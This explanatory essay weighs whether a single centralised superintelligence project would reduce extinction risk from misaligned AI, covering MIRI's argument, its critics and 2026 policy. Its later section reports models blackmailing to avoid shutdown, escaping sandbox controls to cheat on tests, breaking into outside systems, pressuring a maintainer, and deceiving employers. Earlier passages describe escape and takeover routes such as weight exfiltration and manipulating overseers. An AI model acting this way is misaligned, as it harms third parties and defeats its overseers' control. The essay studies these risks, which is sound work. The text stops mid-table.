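# Would a centralised superintelligence project prevent extinction by a misaligned AI?

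## What a centralised project is, and which risk is at issue

In a centralised superintelligence project, one organisation would do all the work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems within a country, a coalition of countries or the whole world. In late 2026, competing companies do that work, mainly in the United States and China. Supporters hope that a builder without competitors would take more care and could stop if the danger grew too great. Sceptics reply that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people no matter who had built it. The two sides often mean different things by "project", and sometimes by "risk".

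### Misalignment, misuse and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at essentially all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make much the same distinction and suggest that superintelligence might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AGI could do the work of AI researchers and help design a better system, which would then help design an even better one.

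An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. Developers adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, until the system's answers and actions score well, rather than writing goals into it directly. A system can therefore score well for reasons its developers never had in mind. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human survival or control. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developers' wishes is not fully aligned, but it is not misaligned in this sense.

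Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against them. Misalignment does not always lead to this, because engineers can switch off a weak misaligned system and train another. They may not be able to do so with a system more capable than its overseers. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a model could escape control even before training ends by copying its own weights to hardware outside the company, speeding up AI research until humans can no longer monitor it reliably, or manipulating the people in charge of it.

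Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI that does what they ask. Suppose a laboratory owns an AI that can design viruses. A terrorist gets a job there, asks for the deadliest virus possible, and receives it. Now suppose instead that everyone at the laboratory is conscientious and asks the AI only for vaccines. In training, however, the AI has acquired a goal of its own, which it can pursue more reliably if nobody can switch it off. It passes every inspection, copies itself to outside machines, and then releases a virus against the people who could have stopped it. Better vetting of staff would have prevented the deaths in the first case but not in the second.

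Alignment, defined this way, therefore does not guarantee good outcomes, since a perfectly aligned superintelligence controlled by a dictator would serve the dictator. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may get ahead, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. The first two are old concerns in the study of international relations and involve what states do to each other. Only the third is at issue here, and only where it ends in extinction. It has to be kept separate because centralisation may reduce some dangers while increasing others. If fewer people have access to the weights, outsiders have less chance to misuse them, but the few insiders could seize more power. Hastings-Woodhouse includes "internal power grabs" among the emergencies for which a government project would need a plan.

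### One country, a coalition or the world

A national project is the only frontier builder in one country. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a case in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control, but takes no position on whether it should. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and gives the president authority over the distribution of essential materials and facilities. By taking up the computing power that frontier training needs, the government might in effect ban such training everywhere else in the country. People dispute whether it could do this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

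An American order does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese models with near-frontier performance were already widely used across the American economy, and that Chinese state policy and capital supported their distribution. A US project could therefore be the only one in the country and still have foreign rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse's project includes a geopolitics division that tracks adversaries' AI progress and prepares for one of them developing AGI. Such a project would have a lead, the time by which the front-running project is ahead of its nearest rival. The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, so the length of the lead depends partly on what American builders release and how well they guard it.

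In a coalition project, several states pool their companies, chips and researchers, and allow no other frontier work on their territory. This ends competition among the members. How much rivalry remains depends more on which states join than on how many. A project of the United States, Japan and the European Union would leave the rivalry with China unchanged, whereas a project of the United States and China would leave few competitors near the frontier.

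A world project has no lawful rivals. Proposals for a shared international laboratory are of this kind, and they assume that states can detect and stop secret projects elsewhere. A world project differs from a halt, an internationally enforced stop to frontier AI development, because one developer keeps working and may go as fast as it chooses.

### Owners, builders and access to the weights

"Nationalised" describes who owns the builder, "single" describes how many builders there are, and "secret" describes who can get the weights. These are separate questions, but in much of the public argument people treat the three terms as though they always go together.

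Whether a project has a single builder is a separate question from whether the state owns it. The American government has owned two competing nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952. If the government used the Defense Production Act to reserve computing power for one contractor, that single builder could remain a private company, although Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the practical result might resemble nationalisation.

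Access to the weights varies independently of both. A builder can keep the weights on its own machines or make them open, so that anyone may download, run and modify them. A state can favour open release too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China uses it as a deliberate strategy for making other countries dependent. The committee found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance buyers want, and its leading recommendation is to build an American alternative. A government worried about foreign AI may therefore end up promoting more open release.

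These differences affect the risk of misalignment. Racing means giving up safety for speed because a rival might finish first. It requires at least two builders, which can be companies, state laboratories or states. Open weights also add risk, because anyone who has them can remove the restraints that a careful builder put in, or train the model further. A proposal that changes only the owner addresses neither racing nor open weights. Going slowly need not mean having one builder. In the scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

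### Where matters stand in late 2026

A national AGI programme has had official backing in the United States since November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All twelve commissioners approved the report, whose first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but adds that AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

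Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the commissioners proposed multiyear contracts for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies" rather than a single builder. They also proposed a "DX" rating, the highest priority the US government can give a defence order in a supplier's queue. Neither measure concerns alignment or would stop the companies from competing with one another. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, at a time when the administration and Congress intended little regulation of the industry.

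The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is a science programme rather than the programme the commissioners wanted, although his executive order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order directs the Department of Energy to join federal datasets, supercomputers and laboratories into one platform, to train scientific models on it, and to identify at least 20 problems for them in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Companies and universities may take part as partners. The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it does not forbid any company from training models. The Department of Energy (2025) said the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. In both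 documents, the comparison with the Manhattan Project seems to be about money and speed more than monopoly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Nationalisation proper came under active discussion in 2026. Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for it followed the release of ChatGPT and returned after Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. Senator Bernie Sanders then argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies. Thierer also cites reports of preliminary talks between administration officials and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about the federal government taking stakes in the companies or sharing their profits. When reporters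 asked Trump about the idea in June, he spoke of making "a partnership in this revolution" and said it would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026).

Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, which is outright government ownership, from a "soft" form made up of equity stakes and profit-sharing, and rejects both. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition, innovation and free speech would suffer. He would rather deal with the problems of AI through broad taxes and generally applicable rules. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacks the federal stakes as hypocrisy by people who used to call their opponents socialists.

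In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published in November, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes much further and argues that the state should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation. He cites the estimate of Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, but he presents seizure above all as a question of sovereignty, of whether a few rich men or the public should hold such a weapon. Confiscation would change who owns AI, so showing that it would reduce the risk Hubinger describes takes a further argument about how a public owner would build AI differently. Soft nationalisation has a more obvious gap, because if the government bought half of every large AI company, there would be as many builders as before, each with the same reasons to hurry.

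No single builder emerged in the autumn either. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that month to slow development, and that on the 29th leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump on frontier model safety. Republican senators meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) found Congress and the president still far from agreeing on what the government's role should be, and proposed a bipartisan commission to work it out. The research organisation RAND has also avoided committing to one path. As summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), its strategy for superintelligence is for the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, including on technology to verify international agreements that do not yet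 exist.

### The question in exact form

Extinction by a misaligned superintelligence requires that someone builds a superintelligence, that at least one such system is misaligned, and that a misaligned one goes on to kill everybody. Over a fixed period, say the rest of this century, the probabilities multiply:

P(extinction by misaligned superintelligence) = P(superintelligence) × P(misaligned, given superintelligence) × P(extinction, given misaligned superintelligence)

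Centralisation could lower any of the three factors. A project that can stop might lower the first. One with time to spare might lower the second, but only as far as attainable safety allows. Attainable safety is the probability that a builder taking every known precaution would produce an aligned superintelligence. Nobody knows how high it is. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's admission that the difficulty of developing safe AI could lie anywhere "from very easy to impossible". The third factor might fall if fewer copies of a dangerous system were running in fewer places. Centralisation could also raise each factor, for instance if a state project spent more than companies would and built superintelligence sooner.

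As an invented example, if the three factors were 80%, 25% and 50% under competition, the risk would be 10%. A centralised project that cut the second factor to 20% and left the others unchanged would reduce the risk to 8%. That reduction of a fifth would be very valuable if the figures were right, but it would be far from prevention. The question is therefore how much centralisation would lower the probability that a misaligned superintelligence causes extinction, compared with the competing companies and countries of late 2026, for each reach a project might have.

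## Why the builder's identity might not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that putting a single builder in charge would hardly lower this probability at all. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have worked on alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they published in September 2025, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth, whichever group had made it. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, applies this to companies and militaries, and to democracies and dictatorships alike. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

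1. Training gives an AI goals that nobody can specify beforehand or inspect afterwards.
2. No builder has a method that fixes this, and none is likely to find one soon.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to remove humans from its path, and could defeat any human opponent.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence soon, everyone dies, and a change of builder does not help.

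Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt rather than a better builder.

### How training produces goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares call AI models "grown, not crafted" because an algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets their weights. They compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Programmers can read ordinary software line by line, but Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode.

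An AI can end up with the wrong goal in two ways. Its builder may reward the wrong thing (a failure of outer alignment), or reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else (a failure of inner alignment). According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about inner alignment, which is why they think the builder's identity is unimportant. A builder's values affect what it chooses to reward, but they don't affect whether the system adopts that goal or another that earns the same reward.

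A small 2022 experiment shows how this can happen. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they later moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked the coin up. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned identical scores in training, so the training algorithm could not tell the two goals apart. When several goals fit the data equally well, an algorithm that favours simple solutions may settle on the simplest goal, even if it isn't the intended one.

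More varied levels would have separated the two goals in CoinRun. But developers cannot include every situation in training, and they cannot safely stage the most important one, in which the system really could seize power.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people evolved to care about sweet food and sex, which used to go along with leaving many descendants, rather than about the number of descendants as such. People now understand what evolution selected for, but they still eat calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. If the analogy holds, a superintelligence could know exactly what its developers intended and still have no desire to do it.

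### Why no builder could correct them

Developers shape current systems mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. MIRI argues that this fails when the raters can no longer judge the work, such as an invention too complex for anyone to check. The training also shapes behaviour, and many different motives can produce good behaviour. MIRI gives the example of a tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer because it connects certain acts with the whip, not because it shares the trainer's wish to live.

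Looking inside the system would be better, but interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs, has explained only part of what happens there. If developers use it during training to reject every version of a model in which they detect a dangerous thought, they may select for dangerous thoughts they cannot detect. Behavioural tests can also miss danger, since Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can frequently tell when they are being tested. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by how they play a board game when they know they are being watched.

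Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again. With a superintelligence, on this view, the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

Some companies have admitted that they lack a solution. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence, and set up a team to find better ones. It disbanded the team ten months later. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. This warning is much weaker than the premise Yudkowsky and Soares need. The signatories describe a danger that depends on speed and ask governments for tools to control the pace.

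In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a worldwide ban on superintelligence research that exempts one shared institute with unlimited time. They answer that an international collaboration of alchemists could no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist could. Merging laboratories helps when each has a different part of the solution. For example, if one knew how to detect an AI's hidden goal and another knew how to remove it, a merger might solve the problem. But if they all lack the same knowledge, merging them does not supply it.

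MIRI thinks more money would not give a crash programme the expertise to recognise a sound solution. The programme's head would already need that expertise to pick out the few people who have it from the many with strong incentives to oversell their own solutions. The programme would then have to reject every bad proposal, even if this meant rejecting all of them for years.

The alchemy comparison is persuasive about pooling but doesn't account for time. Twentieth-century physicists did turn other elements into tiny amounts of gold, once they understood the atomic nucleus. MIRI thinks that generations of researchers might eventually learn to align a superintelligence. Even on MIRI's assumptions, then, a single project could help if it spent those generations on research and built nothing dangerous in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any institute would hold out so long, citing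 the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, but they say they are less confident in their predictions about institutions. The comparison also relies on the assumption that today's researchers know as little about alignment as alchemists knew about gold, which critics of Yudkowsky and Soares dispute.

### Why different goals lead to the same conflict

The third premise draws on two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Neither thesis requires an AI to have feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something in the same sense that the chess program Stockfish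 wants to win, meaning that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win whatever its opponent does.

An AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would calculate more with more computers and electricity. It would calculate none if its developers switched it off or retrained it to do something else. If they built a second superintelligence with a different goal, the first might have to share the world's resources with it. The goal has nothing to do with people, yet the AI would calculate more digits if it took away their power to interfere. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips or prove theorems. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the book's website, adds that such a system would have reason to behave well until it controlled supply chains and had copies of itself running where nobody could find them.

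MIRI describes three routes from there to extinction. The system could use the resources that people live on. It could kill people because they might build a rival. Or it could kill them as a side effect, for instance if its self-replicating factories gave off so much heat that the Earth became uninhabitable within months.

To judge whether a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity, MIRI asks readers to imagine it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, and so do about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up by the same factor, but a system limited by slow experiments would have reason to work with microorganisms and tiny machines, which it could test quickly.

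### Equally deadly does not mean equally likely

Suppose two laboratories study the same virus. If the virus escapes, it will kill the same number of people whichever laboratory it came from, but one laboratory may be less likely to let it escape because it has better filters and better-trained staff.

Similarly, a misaligned superintelligence might be equally deadly whoever built it, even if one builder had a 90% chance of producing one and another had a 30% chance. Replacing the first builder with the second would then cut the risk by two thirds. To conclude that changing the builder does not help, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that every builder is about equally likely to produce a misaligned system. They base their line that "it doesn't matter who's in charge" on humanity's "dismal state of knowledge", meaning that no builder has a method for aligning a superintelligence, although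 the line is easy to misread as following from the deadliness alone.

We can see how much the builder's identity matters by splitting the risk into three probabilities: that someone builds a superintelligence (*s*), that it is misaligned (*m*), and that it causes extinction (*e*). Then P(extinction) = *s* × *m* × *e*.

Let *a* be attainable safety, and let *c* be the share of it that a particular builder achieves, from 0 for a reckless builder to 1 for a perfectly careful one. Then *m* = 1 − *a* × *c*, so two builders can differ in *m* by at most *a*. The table, in which all the numbers are invented, compares a hasty builder (*c* = 0.5) with a perfectly careful one (*c* = 1).

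| Assumption about alignment | Builder | *s* | *m* | *e* | P(extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly impossible (*a* = 4%) | Hasty | 90% | 98% | 95% | 84% |
| Nearly impossible (*a* = 4%) | Careful | 90% | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Hard but possible (*a* = 90%) | Hasty | 90% | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| Hard but possible (*a* = 90%) | Careful | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |

If alignment is nearly impossible, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that even a perfect builder would change very little. The builder's identity matters most if alignment is hard enough that careless builders fail but careful ones can succeed. In that case, the careful builder removes more than four fifths of the risk. The table leaves out a third case, in which alignment is so easy that even a hasty builder almost always succeeds. The builder's identity again matters little, because there is hardly any risk to remove.

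A different builder could also change *s*, the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence. If alignment is nearly impossible, a project that cut *s* from 90% to 30% would reduce the risk from 84% to 28%, far more than any amount of care in building one would. But *s* covers all builders, and MIRI observes that a cautious project may halt voluntarily without stopping incautious ones. The last factor, *e*, depends on whether a builder could contain a misaligned system. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could.

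### How hard alignment is

According to *IABIED Book Review*, well-informed critics of the book dispute its claim about the difficulty of alignment more than any other. Kraus rejects the book's analogy with evolution because AI developers watch over the process, pause it, set clever tests and change course, whereas no engineer did this for natural selection. Kraus thinks the comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security are equally open to challenge, since the precursors of a superintelligence are so far mostly harmless chat assistants. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence.

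This last complaint is partly unfair, because nobody can collect direct evidence about a superintelligence before one exists, and the CoinRun experiment does show an AI acquiring the wrong goal. However, it does not show how often this would happen to developers who knew of the problem and trained against it.

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that the danger is serious but puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he notes that defenders of the book call present safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. He asks how anyone can be so sure it will stay insufficient, even with extra time and help from AI systems near the human level. He favours many partial measures at once, including some that would slow progress. Another commenter asked in reply how small measures could add up to a delay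 of several decades, or to an AI that does not kill everyone.

Much of the disagreement is about how much AI could help with alignment research. If near-future systems can do this research well and are safe enough to use, the attainable level of safety could rise quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus acknowledges the difficulty but finds it hard to rule out systems capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

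Yudkowsky and Soares give good reason to think that attainable safety might be low. But the builder's identity is irrelevant only if attainable safety is close to zero, and analogies with evolution and alchemy are too imprecise to show that it is. If attainable safety were only 30%, a perfectly careful builder would reduce *m* to 70%, while a hasty builder who achieved half of it would leave *m* at 85%. Reducing the chance of a misaligned superintelligence by 15 percentage points would be worth a great deal of effort.

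### Whether a takeover would succeed

Kraus uses a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book to argue that intelligence is not the same as power. In the story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. People could have made each of these steps harder. The company that built Sable could have guarded the weights better, the laboratories could have tightened security, and cheap language models could have reviewed everything Sable wrote for signs of scheming. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might bargain with each other and leave people out.

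Most of the safeguards Kraus lists are the builder's responsibility, so if they work at all, a careful builder could lower *e* as well as *m*. They look most useful against a system only somewhat more capable than people. They may only delay one that outclasses its guards as thoroughly as Stockfish outclasses a beginner.

Other critics question whether a misaligned system would kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* points out that humans have not wiped out monkeys, although doing so might serve human aims better. Mathematicians have tried to strengthen the argument about power by proving that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of these results to support predictions of existential risk. Showing that power would be useful to a system falls well short of showing that the system will take power from everyone.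 A system with modest goals may have little to gain from a war. *Instrumental Convergence* itself links the desire for the whole universe to preferences with no upper limit.

MIRI compares people to horses in response to the idea that a superintelligence would find people worth keeping. Once people had cars, they in effect stopped trading with horses and made surplus horses into glue. After that, horses' survival depended on how much people cared about them. The example of monkeys does not really contradict this, since many people care about monkeys, and a superintelligence might care about nothing of the kind. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

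### Whether weaker systems would give warning

If dangerous goals showed up first in systems too weak to do much damage, developers could study them and improve their methods for the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would fail once an AI could kill the people testing it. Methods that worked on AIs that were safe to test may fail on that one, just as a spacecraft may pass every test on Earth and break down near Mars. Kraus objects that they never explain why the change from one kind of AI to the other should be so abrupt. If capabilities grew in small steps, each generation might be similar enough to the last for the old methods to keep working.

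How fast AI improves once it does its own research therefore matters a good deal. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress, at the current rate, in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to much larger jumps. He suggests this modest estimate may explain much of why he is more hopeful than some others who worry about takeover.

Warnings help only if people act on them. In the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, as soon as its training ends, yet its developers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful regulations. Kraus calls this implausible. The employees' statement in *Pacing the Frontier* gives Kraus some support, because it is a public alarm raised before anyone has built a superintelligence. But the signatories also wrote that competition pressures each company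 and country not to slow down alone. If so, people may see a warning and still carry on, and whether they do depends partly on how many builders there are.

### What experts estimate

Researchers often call a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe their "P(doom)". In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that the median was also about 5% under most other wordings of the question,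 and 10% under one.

Well-known individuals disagree just as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Yudkowsky at over 95%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, like Bengio and Hinton a pioneer of deep learning, puts the figure at effectively zero. The same survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, which makes the median researcher's estimate weaker evidence. People who know the concepts well often chose to study them because they were already worried, so their higher figures need discounting too. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, put the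 chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

In the most careful recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The median estimate was a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid, and 2% if it was slow. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything on that scale could happen. Extinction would have to be less likely than this, and the figures include catastrophes that AI might cause without being misaligned.

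*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question in its 2023 wording. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary much less than people's do. Since the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, this agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right.

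These figures don't show how much a change of builder would help, because each is a single number for the whole chain of events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also breaks the risk into probabilities that multiply, using four, and reports that there appear to be no expert estimates for any of them. Two experts could both put the total risk at about 10% for very different reasons. One who thinks superintelligence unlikely this century but almost impossible to align might put *s* at 11% and both *m* and *e* at 95%. Another might put *s* at 90%, *m* at 22% and *e* at 50%. For the first expert, almost the only way to reduce the risk is to make sure that nobody builds a superintelligence, while the second could expect a more careful builder to remove a large part of it.

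## What tests of models from different developers show

Tests of current models provide some evidence on whether a better builder would reduce the risk. Models from different companies should fail in similar ways if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that every builder lacks the same knowledge, and some companies' models should fail much less often than others if a builder's care matters. Researchers tested both predictions in 2026, and the results fit both. They mostly tested agents, which are AI models that use tools such as email or a programming environment to work through a task in many steps with little supervision.

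### The same failures at different companies

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from different developers in invented office scenarios, and some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *AM-Bench* that the study used only three scenarios, all contrived, and put the models under immediate time pressure. But more capable models still show such failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe newer cases in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

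Failures have also occurred outside invented scenarios. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, several of the company's models, working under reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did this to cheat on a test.

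OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to models cheating for higher scores, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. The CoinRun experiment showed the same problem on a very small scale.

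OpenAI had plenty of money and staff, but information did not reach the right people. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May, yet the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. These agents were built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused,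 and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic found four other incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists further incidents with models from Meta and Google.

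For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

This many companies are unlikely to have made unrelated mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, suspect that training favours models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They replayed the July incident in simulation with seven models. Six often carried on with the attack even though, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind most of the original incident, often concluded on invalid grounds that its human target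 was simulated. All the invalid arguments that the researchers catalogued pointed towards that conclusion. The researchers had no details of how the companies train their models, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Even if the failures do have a shared cause, that supports Yudkowsky and Soares only if a careful builder could not remove it. All the leading companies reward models for completing tasks. Perhaps a builder could prevent most of these failures by taking impossible tasks out of training and rewarding a model for admitting defeat. The cause would then be a common practice that a more patient builder could change. But if every known way of training a capable agent produced the same behaviour, even a patient builder could not avoid it until somebody invented a better way. The incidents are compatible with either explanation.

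The companies are also not fully independent examples. They train their models on much of the same human writing, and the House committee found that Chinese developers have built partly on American models. The most serious incidents took place under similar conditions, in hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards off, so some of the resemblance between companies may come from the way people test their models.

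### How much the rates differ

AM-Bench allows a broader comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave ten models from five companies ordinary office jobs in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. While doing two or three simple tasks, the model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and a chance to counter it by improper means, such as deceiving its employer. The researchers never pointed out either one directly. They wrote 35 scenarios and ran each 25 times, which gave 875 runs per model.

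Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the improper course in 62.1% of runs, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 54.6%, xAI's Grok 4.20 at 36.3%, DeepSeek-R1 at 33.1%, four OpenAI models at between 4.2% and 18.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.2%. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, no model exceeded 1.3%, so the models were reacting to the situation rather than misbehaving at random.

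Models from the same company also differed. The rate fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for its successor. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 did worse than the full model, but the larger of the two Gemini models did worse than the smaller. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judged the answers. Its judgments agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 105, but it sometimes interpreted neutral phrases as malicious. There was only one scenario for each combination of industry and threat, so the exact figures could easily change with another set of scenarios.

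The companies' ranking changes from test to test. Anthropic's models did best in AM-Bench, but one of them, Mythos 5, did worst in the AISI incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none with the other five models.

To find out how typical this was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model refrained, they examined the reasons in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

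| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
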